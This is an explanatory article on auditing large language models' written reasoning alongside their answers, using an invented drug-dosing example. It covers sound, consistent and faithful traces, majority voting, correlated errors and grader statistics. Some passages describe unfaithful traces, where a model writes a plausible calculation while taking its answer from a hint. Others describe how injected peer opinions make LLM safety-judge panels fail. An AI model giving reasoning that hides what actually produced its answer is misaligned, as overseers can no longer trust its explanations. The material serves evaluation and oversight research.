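# Auditing the Reasoning of Large Language Models Alongside Their Answers in Safety-Critical Use

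## Answers, written reasoning and what an audit checks

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most current models write out some working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer a hard question. An audit of reasoning examines this trace as well as the answer, usually because someone wants to use the model where mistakes hurt people, such as in checking drug doses or supervising another AI system. A model can reach a correct answer through a faulty argument, and a score that counts only answers will miss the fault.

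### How a trace comes about

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the question and the text it has produced so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The final answer is the last part of this text, so the model generates it with the trace as part of its input.

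Because the model picks each token at random, the same question can yield two different traces. A trace might usually open with "convert the weight to kilograms" and less often with "multiply by the dose", and the opening shapes everything after it. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew 16 traces per question at a temperature of 0.7 in *Filtered Reasoning Score*. Conclusions also vary. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which models judged the same items repeatedly. The models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature one. Majority voting uses this variation by sampling several answers and returning the most frequent one.

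Written reasoning began as a prompting technique. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was enough to elicit it. Developers now train "reasoning models", which *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes as models that generate long chains of tokens before committing to an answer. In prominent published recipes, such as those for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, the reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is right. Such training favours traces that help the model reach right answers, but does not require them to be valid derivations.

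An auditor may not get the full reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) received only summaries from Gemini 3.1 Pro and no reasoning from GPT-5.4 under its default settings.

Benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, mostly ignore the trace. They measure final-answer accuracy, the share of final answers that match a reference answer. This takes little work and is repeatable, but it hides differences in reasoning. Pathak and colleagues found two models tied at 63.6% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. When a language model graded the reasoning in each model's most confident traces, their scores differed by 16.5 points on a 100-point scale.

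MedCalc-Bench, a test of clinical calculations, accepted any final number within 5% of the reference. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) separately checked the formula, the values taken from the patient's notes and the arithmetic, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. They also applied a much tighter rounding rule, so hidden reasoning errors don't account for the whole drop.

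### Soundness, consistency and faithfulness

In an invented case, a child weighs 66 pounds, and the protocol gives 15 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 400 mg. Sixty-six pounds is 30 kg, and 30 × 15 is 450 mg. That exceeds the maximum, so the dose is 400 mg.

A trace is *sound* if its claims are true and its steps support its conclusion. The working just given is sound. If the model instead reads the weight as 66 kg, multiplies to get 990 mg, applies the maximum and answers 400 mg, the answer is right but the trace is unsound. The misreading is also a *load-bearing error*, meaning one on which the argument for the final answer depends, because without that step nothing left in the trace supports 400 mg. A false remark that 66 pounds is typical for a three-year-old would also make the trace unsound, but the dose would not depend on it. Wang and colleagues list confused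 units among the common errors in clinical calculation, with the example of a blood value in micromoles per litre going into a formula that expects milligrams per decilitre.

Steps can also fail to support a conclusion even when every number is correct. Sun and colleagues built a solution to a puzzle about 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution correctly states that there must be 20 trucks, but the only reason it gives is that 20 produces the right total, so it never derives the answer.

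*Consistency* is agreement between the conclusion reached in the trace and the answer that accompanies it. If the working ends at 400 mg and the answer line reads 450 mg, a reader can see that the two are inconsistent without knowing any pharmacology. Santano stresses the advantage of being able to judge consistency from the text alone, including in old transcripts. Santano found inconsistency rates from 0% to 26% across models and safety tests, using a somewhat broader definition that also counts reasoning too thin to have produced the answer. The 26% came from Gemini 3.1 Pro's summaries, so the summarising may have introduced some of those inconsistencies.

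*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Suppose the question also includes a colleague's note suggesting 400 mg, and the model would have given whatever figure the note contained, but it writes out the correct calculation. The trace is sound and consistent but unfaithful, because the model took its answer from the note.

Careful reading of a trace cannot reveal whether it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They also argued for measuring faithfulness by degree, because every explanation simplifies. Testing it requires experiments that change the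 question or the trace and record what happens to the answer. Pathak and colleagues use "faithfulness" for a different property, a grader's view of a trace's internal consistency.

The dosing case can be arranged so that a trace has any one of the properties and lacks the other two.

| Working in the trace | Answer | What produced the answer | Only property present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 lb is 30 kg; 450 mg; maximum applies, so 400 mg | 450 mg | A colleague's note suggesting 450 mg | Soundness |
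| 66 kg; 990 mg; maximum applies, so 400 mg | 400 mg | A colleague's note suggesting 400 mg | Consistency |
| 66 kg; 990 mg; maximum applies, so 400 mg | 4 g | The written calculation, then a slip in converting to grams | Faithfulness |

In the last row, the written working affects the answer, and the error comes after the working ends. If an experimenter changed the maximum in that trace to 300 mg, the answer would become 3 g.

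### Right answers with unsound reasoning

Setting faithfulness aside, an auditor who grades both the answer and the reasoning can sort every response into one of four cells. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) sorted 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 very hard physics questions. The table gives their count and a dosing example for each cell.

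| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 30 kg, 450 mg, maximum applied; answer 400 mg (130 solutions) | 66 kg, 990 mg, maximum applied; answer 400 mg (24 solutions) |
| **Wrong answer** | 30 kg, 450 mg, maximum applied; answer 450 mg (no solutions) | 66 kg, 990 mg, maximum forgotten; answer 990 mg (83 solutions) |

The empty cell is unsurprising, because where true claims and valid steps guarantee a conclusion, a wrong answer requires either a slip between the trace and the answer or a wrong reference answer. The second is plausible, since Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed closely to be faulty. In diagnosis, evidence only makes a conclusion probable, so good reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. *TRACE* (2026) describes a chemistry case that nearly fits the empty cell, in which a model reasoned correctly that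 oxygen is a weaker oxidant in basic solutions, then picked the option that paired "weaker" with the wrong second word.

Roughly one right answer in six came with a reasoning error. Most of these errors were fairly harmless. Eight were in a side branch of the reasoning or were corrected before the end, seven concerned supplementary claims, and seven were calculation mistakes that didn't change the conclusion. The answer depended on the error in only two cases. In one of them, the question was whether a mute raises or lowers a violin's resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but its reason was that the amplitude falls, and amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

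Even two cases in 237 are a concern, because conditions can change. If the next child weighs 33 pounds, or 15 kg, the right dose is 225 mg. The same misreading gives 33 × 15 = 495 mg, which the maximum cuts to 400 mg, nearly 80% too much. The maximum had hidden the error until then, and a test set of heavier children would never have exposed it.

Puduppully and colleagues measured how often correct answers and valid traces occur together under such a shift. They trained very small models on synthetic school mathematics in which a program can verify every step. On problems of familiar length, correct answers nearly always had valid traces, and valid traces nearly always led to correct answers. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only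 because a step used the wrong quantities. Traces that are reliable on familiar work may therefore be unreliable on unfamiliar work, at least in models of this size.

A faulty explanation is a more immediate problem for a professional who relies on it. A pharmacist who reads the faulty trace may use its weight of 66 kg for the next drug, which has no maximum dose. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that explanations help clinicians decide when to follow a system and when to overrule it. They cite a study in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the relevant parts of the image. They also acknowledge studies in which explanations increased over-reliance. This evidence concerns explanations added to opaque classifiers, but a fluent written argument could plausibly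 both help clinicians judge a system's answers and increase over-reliance.

Checking answers alone can also miss rare but serious errors. Suppose a model gives a dangerous dose once in 2,000 cases. A test of 1,000 cases has about a 61% chance of containing no dangerous doses, which would give the model a perfect record. If the misreading that causes those doses appears in one trace in 50, usually hidden because the dose is capped at the maximum, the same test should contain about 20 instances of it.

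### The case for judging by outcomes alone

If a model's answers are reliably right on representative cases, its reasoning may not matter. Suppose a model makes 10 dosing errors in 10,000 cases drawn from the wards where it will work, and the pharmacists there make 50. A hospital that rejects the model because its written reasoning looks poor will harm more patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Persuasive reasoning can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory of how cancer spreads, which trials later refuted. Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts' explanations often don't match the process behind their judgements either.

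Research on reasoning traces gives this view some support. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that models trained on deliberately mismatched traces often matched or outperformed models trained on correct ones, especially on unfamiliar problems. If a trace can help without being meaningful, an auditor may learn little about the answer from the trace's faults.

*Putting explainable AI in context* summarizes the critics' reply in the medical debate. They argue that machine learning detects correlations without causes, which makes an uninterpretable system dangerous and could erode patients' trust in their doctors. Those who would judge a system by its outcomes can answer that a good enough trial would catch the danger, but that depends heavily on whether the trial's cases are representative. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language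 Models*, cite a finding that a leading model's correctness on exam questions only weakly predicted its correctness on real clinical cases. This is a strong reason to distrust exam scores, but it supports using better test cases as much as it supports reading traces.

Part of the dispute can be tested experimentally. Most directly, researchers would collect correct answers and have graders judge whether each reasoning trace is sound, without seeing the reference answers. They would then change the conditions (new units, lighter patients, no maximum dose) and see whether answers with unsound traces fail more often than answers with sound traces to equally difficult questions. If they don't, the outcomes-only view would be much better supported.

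Existing results are mixed on whether valid reasoning predicts accuracy on other problems. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces swapped between unrelated problems, and the models answered 82% of familiar problems correctly without ever producing a valid trace. On harder problems, their accuracy fell to about 17%, close to the score from always answering zero. Models trained on lightly scrambled traces also never produced a valid trace, but they kept their accuracy on the harder problems. Pathak and colleagues found that models with better reasoning scores on one benchmark tended to do better on others, but their grader could see the correct answer, so the reasoning score may partly measure accuracy.

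A trial could randomly give some professionals the answer alone and others the answer with its trace, then count the wrong doses each group fails to catch. For rare harms, hospitals would have to log incidents and check whether earlier audits had found the weakness behind each one.

### Measuring a grader

Most of these studies need a grader (a person or model that judges traces), and graders make mistakes. Four statistics describe how closely a grader's judgments match trusted labels.

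*Sensitivity* is the share of faulty traces that the grader flags. *Specificity* is the share of sound traces that it passes. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, so guessing scores 0.5. *Kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is calculated as κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each party applied its labels at random, at its usual rates.

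Suppose 20 of 100 traces are faulty, and a grader flags 12 of those and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Its sensitivity is 0.60, its specificity 0.90 and its balanced accuracy 0.75. It agrees with the trusted labels on 84 traces. Chance alone would produce agreement on 68, because the grader flags 20% of traces and 20% are labelled faulty (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68), so kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.50. A grader that passed every trace would agree with the labels on 80, but its sensitivity and kappa would both be zero.

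Real graders show the same gap. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement with human judges on one popular benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Sensitivity alone can also make a grader look better than it is. One model in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues caught 97% of faulty solutions by flagging nearly everything, and its balanced accuracy was 0.525. *AdversaBench* (2026) notes that kappa, too, can mislead, because it falls sharply when one label dominates, even if the graders largely agree on the hard cases. A low kappa on a set of almost entirely sound traces may therefore reflect the mix of labels more than the quality of the graders.

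## What majority voting does with unreliable reasoning

Majority voting needs neither a grader nor a reference answer, so it appeals to people who doubt a model's reasoning but lack the resources to check it. It often raises final-answer accuracy, but it doesn't change the reasoning in any of the sampled traces. When the samples share a mistake, voting can make a frequent error nearly certain.

### The voting rule

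Suppose a model answers a question N times, and each sample i consists of a trace zᵢ and a final answer yᵢ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule, which in slightly plainer notation is

ŷ = argmax over y of Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = y]

The term 1[yᵢ = y] equals 1 if sample i gave the answer y and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for y, and ŷ is the answer with the most votes. If five samples of the earlier dosing question give 400, 400, 450, 400 and 990 mg, the rule returns 400 mg. The formula doesn't include the traces, so the result would be the same if all three samples that answered 400 mg had misread 66 pounds as 66 kilograms and reached that answer only because of the maximum dose.

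If a question has two possible answers and each sample independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of three votes is right 64.8% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). With 15 votes the majority is right about 79% of the time, and with 101 votes about 98%.

Suppose that half of the correct samples have sound traces and none of the wrong ones do. Then 30% of all traces are sound. Drawing more samples does not change how the model writes each one, so the share stays at 30%.

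A user usually sees one trace beside the answer. If the software picks that trace at random from the winning samples, voting raises the chance that it is sound, because the traces with losing answers drop out. But with 101 votes, the system would give the right answer about 98% of the time and show a sound trace only half as often, about 49% of the time. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) investigates the separate question of whether voting affects faithfulness.

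*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that voting can also work when most samples are wrong. If 30% of samples give the right dose and the other 70% are split evenly among seven wrong doses, the right dose will win if enough samples are drawn. The right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one, so the result depends on how the errors are spread as well as how many there are.

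### When samples repeat a mistake

The calculation above gave every sample a 60% chance of being right on every question, but real questions differ in difficulty. Suppose samples are right 72.5% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. A single sample is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 72.5% + 0.2 × 10%), but accuracy now approaches 80% as votes are added, because the vote almost always returns the wrong answer on the harder fifth.

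| Votes | Accuracy if every question is equally hard | Accuracy if a fifth of questions are much harder | Share of traces that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 15 | 79% | 78% | 30% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 30% |

The two cases look nearly identical at 15 votes, so an early gain in accuracy is a poor guide to where voting will stop helping. Agreement can also be misleading. On the hard questions, about nine samples in ten give the same wrong answer, while on the others only about seven in ten give the right one. With 15 votes, about 39% of the answers that win at least 12 votes are wrong, compared with 22% of all answers. These numbers come from an extreme invented case. In real data, answers with high agreement are usually wrong less often, but sometimes still far more often than a user would expect.

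In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples and checked whether all of them meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of fully repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. These are older models answering short factual questions, so the trend may not hold for current reasoning models.

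Detectors that rely on disagreement between samples also work poorly on repeated errors. One of them, semantic entropy, measures how much several samples differ in meaning. Tan and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on errors that repeated. The second score is slightly worse than guessing because a fully repeated error looks more certain than many correct answers.

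An answer that most, but not all, samples agree on can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per question, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computing course. One test set was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed less often, but its majority answers were right slightly more often (52% against 48%).

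Across models and test sets, agreement correlated only weakly with correctness, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority vote picked the same answer in every order, regardless of its position, on only 35% of the questions.

The 48% figure needs some care because the participants wrote their own prompts, did not record the exact model version, and ran GPT-4.1 without asking for step-by-step reasoning. In a smaller repeat with a recorded version, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often but were no more accurate. When the participants asked GPT-4.1-mini for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate among high-agreement answers fell from 39% but was still 28%.

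Newer and more accurate models have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, mostly from professional exams, and varied features such as the wording, the order of the options and the language. They measured agreement across these variants, not across repeated samples. Accepting only answers with an agreement score of at least 0.8 would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of the errors would still have been accepted. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

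An obvious remedy is to use a second model. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They then trained a classifier on the internal activations of a second model as well as those of the first. In one test, adding the second model's activations raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.73 to 0.83.

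Different models' errors still overlap more than independent errors would. Zhang and colleagues found 159 items on which both models were wrong with high agreement, whereas independent errors would have produced about 45 shared errors of any kind. In a small comparison by Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. A second model can catch many repeated errors, but its agreement is therefore weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be.

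### Losing on most questions while gaining on average

Majority voting can make a model worse on most questions without lowering its average accuracy. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on each of two questions, and on both, one wrong answer is more common than the right one. On a third question it is right 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer is as common as the right one. With enough votes, accuracy falls to nearly zero on the first two questions and rises to nearly 100% on the third, so the average stays at about one in three.

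*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a single sample with a vote over 64 samples for two small models on GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because gains of as much as 66 or 70 percentage points on a few questions outweighed many smaller losses. Qwen is the better evidence because Llama's starting score was barely above the 25% that guessing would give. Neither model is a reasoning model, and the test set's wrong options are deliberately plausible.

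If software could identify the questions on which voting will do harm, it could answer those from a single sample. One of the two methods Bahuguna tried for doing this without a reference answer drew eight samples, accepted their majority answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. For Qwen this scored 36.8%, almost the same as voting over 64 samples on every question. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. Even in the group of questions with the highest agreement, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

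The other method averaged token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token, over the whole response. It also failed to beat plain voting. The responses averaged about 600 tokens and the answer was only one of them, so the average entropy mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

Bahuguna then looked at the answer token alone. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the nearest alternative. He infers that the trace has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter. If so, the variation that voting relies on comes from differences between traces, and an auditor who wants to know why samples disagree would have to read the traces.

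### How reasoning changes the spread of errors

None of these studies isolates the effect of reasoning, because reasoning models usually also differ from other models in their training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. He ran an 8-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter version both ways, so each comparison used identical weights. He also ran four models from two other families. For each of the 1,171 problems, he drew eight samples from each of the eight model settings, for a total of 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

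To measure how far wrong answers cluster, Althoubi used a collision index. For one problem with n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the particular wrong answer a, it is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

C is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose two of eight samples answer the dosing question correctly with 400 mg. If the six wrong answers are all different, C is 0 and 400 mg wins with two votes. If three say 990 mg, two say 450 mg and one says 495 mg, C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5), or about 0.27, and 990 mg wins by three votes to two. If all six say 990 mg, C is 1 and 990 mg wins by six votes to two. The share of correct samples is the same in all three cases, but the correct answer wins only in the first, where no two wrong samples agree.

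The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five test sets), by a median of 0.133. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model appear below, along with the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are mathematics problems with open-ended answers, and GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice.

| Test set | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | Problems mostly wrong, reasoning on | Problems mostly wrong, reasoning off |
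|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 3% | 11% |
| AIME | 0.26 | 0.14 | 17% | 80% |
| AMC | 0.25 | 0.22 | 6% | 31% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 | 0.65 | 34% | 47% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15% | 21% |

On open-ended mathematics problems, the models produced roughly half as many distinct answers with reasoning on. On multiple-choice questions, they used the same set of options with reasoning on or off, but their errors were more concentrated on particular options with it on. A fixed preference for, say, option C could not explain this change, because the weights and questions were the same in both conditions.

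Reasoning makes a model more accurate, so the problems it still gets wrong are fewer and harder, and errors might cluster more on hard problems anyway. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both settings made at least two errors. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough problems left, and in all nine the index was higher with reasoning on. This consistent direction is the main evidence, because many of the individual differences are too uncertain to stand alone. The ten comparisons also come from only two pairs of models in one family.

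Voting removed about the same share of errors with reasoning on as with it off, even though clustered errors should make voting less useful. On MATH-500, moving from one sample to eight raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.6 points from 94.8% with reasoning on, and by 5.0 points from 84.4% with it off. The gain was smaller with reasoning on because the model had far fewer errors left to remove. Voting removed 31% of those errors with reasoning on and 32% with it off. Averaged over all eight model settings, it removed 25% in both groups.

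Althoubi explains the balance by two opposing effects. When fewer than half the samples are right, clustered errors make it harder for the right answer to win the vote, but reasoning also makes such problems rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, they made up 13.6% of problems with reasoning on and 36.9% with it off. The spread of errors can decide the vote only on these problems, although on some of them every sample was wrong and no vote could help. Because reasoning leaves fewer problems exposed to the harm from clustering, that harm hardly shows in overall accuracy.

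The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the harm is weak. On problems where some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the other models, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The close balance is also specific to MATH-500. On the other four test sets together, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

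Althoubi also gives clustering as the reason agreement failed in Bahuguna's study. It can't be the whole reason, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. Errors can cluster without a reasoning mode, and turning one on appears to make them cluster more.

### Giving some votes more weight

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to votes from samples that seem more trustworthy. Six used a single signal each, such as the length of the response, the number of hedging words or the probability the model gave its answer, and the seventh combined all six. Across eight model settings and five test sets, none of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, only five looked significant, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

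The weights rarely mattered because weighted and plain voting chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. In the rest, weighted voting was right 56.3% of the time. In the combined method for Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer counted in its favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. The larger Qwen3 model showed no such reversal, but developers can't assume that weights fitted in one setting will work in another.

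These results cover weighting with eight samples per question, so they don't rule out discarding weak samples or using a different signal. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a signal that works better. The method cuts a trace partway through, has the model write the rest again and checks whether it reaches the same answer. Across five reasoning models and four test sets, correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones. Weighting votes this way matched the best accuracy of plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. This saving in computation is compatible with Althoubi's finding that weights seldom improve the final result. The method tests only whether an answer recurs, so a trace could score well if the model repeats the same misreading.

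Methods that pick from existing samples cannot return a right answer that no sample contains. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that this limit held such methods back on competition mathematics. It also separates rescues, where a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, from regressions, where a method replaces a right majority answer with a wrong one. A method with 30 rescues and 25 regressions has the same net gain as one with five rescues and no regressions, but a hospital would have good reason to prefer the second. Systems such as AgentAuditor take another approach and compare the traces themselves before choosing an answer.

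### When the input misleads every sample

Samples can also go wrong together because they share the same faulty input. *FinVeriQA* (2026), which tests AI agents that answer financial questions, changed figures in the documents the agents read. Agreement among five samples from a Mistral model stayed at 0.59 while accuracy fell to zero, because all five were reading the same wrong number. A checker that looked at the same passage flagged only 35% of the answers, since the passage contained the wrong figure. Using independent evidence to check where the figure came from left 23% of errors unflagged.

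An input can mislead a model even if nothing in it is false. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that left the correct answer unchanged. Each model answered every version five times. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the passage also lowered the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. But the share whose answer followed from the written reasoning barely changed (85.9% to 84.6%), and the score for answer stability across the five runs also stayed nearly the same (0.878 to 0.869).

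The traces therefore remained consistent while fewer of them were sound, so checking for contradictions or disagreement would not have revealed much. Akimitsu did not take a majority vote, but one would have corrected little because the answers were so stable.

With the irrelevant passage present, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models gave less consistent answers. This seems to conflict with Althoubi's results, but the studies measured different things. Akimitsu compared different models at temperature zero, and only five of them had no reasoning mode. The stability score also covered both right and wrong answers, and it changed little, falling by 0.015 for models that reason by default. Althoubi compared the same weights at a higher temperature and counted matches only among wrong answers. His study gives more direct evidence about how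 reasoning affects a vote, but it includes no misleading passages, and reasoning may change errors differently when such passages cause them.

Panels of different models are vulnerable as well. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open-weight models judge whether content from six datasets was unsafe. Each model judged an item alone, then again after a message listing the opinions of six invented peers. In one condition the peers all gave the wrong label, and in another they all abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did.

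If each model falsely flags harmless items with probability p, independently of the others, the panel does so with probability

P = Σₖ₌₄⁶ C(6, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁶⁻ᵏ

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from six. At p = 0.3 the panel's false-alarm rate is only 7%, but at p = 0.875 it is 97%. Voting amplifies whichever tendency is already strong. Hu and Qu made the same calculation with each model's own error rate and compared it with what happened.

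| What the models saw | Average model's false alarms | Panel's false alarms | Panel's false alarms if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six peers who wrongly said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

With the wrong message, the panel flagged every harmless item. The message made each model wrong so often that a majority vote would have failed even if the models' errors had been otherwise independent. An auditor who checks only whether the members' errors overlap would miss this, so the auditor also has to measure each member's error rate in the conditions the panel will face.

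The effect was much weaker in the other direction. Models switched about 75% of the time when peers pushed them towards "unsafe" and 17% when peers pushed them towards "safe", so the panel missed only slightly more harmful items than before. Some models were also easier to sway than others. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini changed 8–20% of its correct "safe" verdicts, depending on the dataset, and GPT-5.4-mini changed 12–58%. An instruction to think independently reversed 44% of the shifted verdicts in the one model where Hu and Qu could estimate this reliably. They suggest keeping the reviewers' contexts separate, so that one misleading message cannot reach the whole panel.

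### Where voting helps

Voting works best when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one and the wrong answers vary. This is often true of school mathematics problems with open-ended answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports an early result in which voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* puts the usual gain on standard test sets at 5–20%.

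Voting can also help reasoning models that still make errors. In Althoubi's tests, using eight votes instead of one raised the average accuracy of the four reasoning models by 9.2 points on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and by 5.3 points on GPQA Diamond. On problems that a model mostly got right, voting produced a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time. When the models judged items alone, the safety panel had a false alarm rate of 21.6%, compared with 36.4% for its average member. The panel's rate would have been 8.6% if the models' errors had been independent.

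Agreement is also useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stopped once the samples reached a consensus. It used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Compared with always voting over 64 samples, Bahuguna's agreement rule needed 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, with almost no loss of accuracy. Extra votes add little when the samples already agree, even if they agree on a wrong answer.

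A developer who uses agreement as a sign that an answer is safe to accept needs to know how often agreed answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring this on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on agreement in a new field. For drug doses, the set would have to include conditions that could mislead every sample at once, such as weights in pounds or an out-of-date protocol in the prompt. If the set contained only cases without these problems, agreement would look safer than it is.

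## Checking the written steps

Voting does not change the traces, so finding out whether their reasoning is sound requires checking them directly. A checker splits a trace into steps, decides what counts as a false step, judges each step and combines the judgments. Each of these choices can change the verdict on a trace, and they explain much of the disagreement between published estimates of how often right answers rest on faulty reasoning.

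### Splitting the trace and defining a false step

The easiest way to split a trace is to have the model number its steps. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, did this and split the text at the numbers with a short program. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, split unnumbered solutions automatically and joined pieces under 12 tokens to their neighbours so that every step contained enough to judge. The size of the steps affects the result. If a step contains three calculations and one is wrong, the whole step fails, but the same text cut into three steps has one failure and two passes.

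The definition of a false step matters more. The dosing trace misreads 66 pounds as 66 kg, multiplies by 15 to get 990 mg and applies the 400 mg maximum. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) counts a step as valid if it follows from the question and the earlier steps, assuming those earlier steps are correct. By this rule only the misreading is false, because 66 × 15 is 990. The grading instructions for the Hard2Verify benchmark, reproduced in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), by contrast, count any step that builds on an earlier error as wrong, so all three steps fail.

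The two rules agree on where the trace first goes wrong, which is one reason many checkers look only for the first false step. ProcessBench tests such checkers on solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, the checker must find the earliest error or report that there is none. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the benchmark score is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. A checker that is right on 90% of the sound solutions and 50% of the faulty ones scores 64%, and one that accepts every solution scores zero.

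The first false step is not always the important one. If the dosing trace began with a false statement about the typical weight of a three-year-old, a checker that stopped there would never reach the misread weight.

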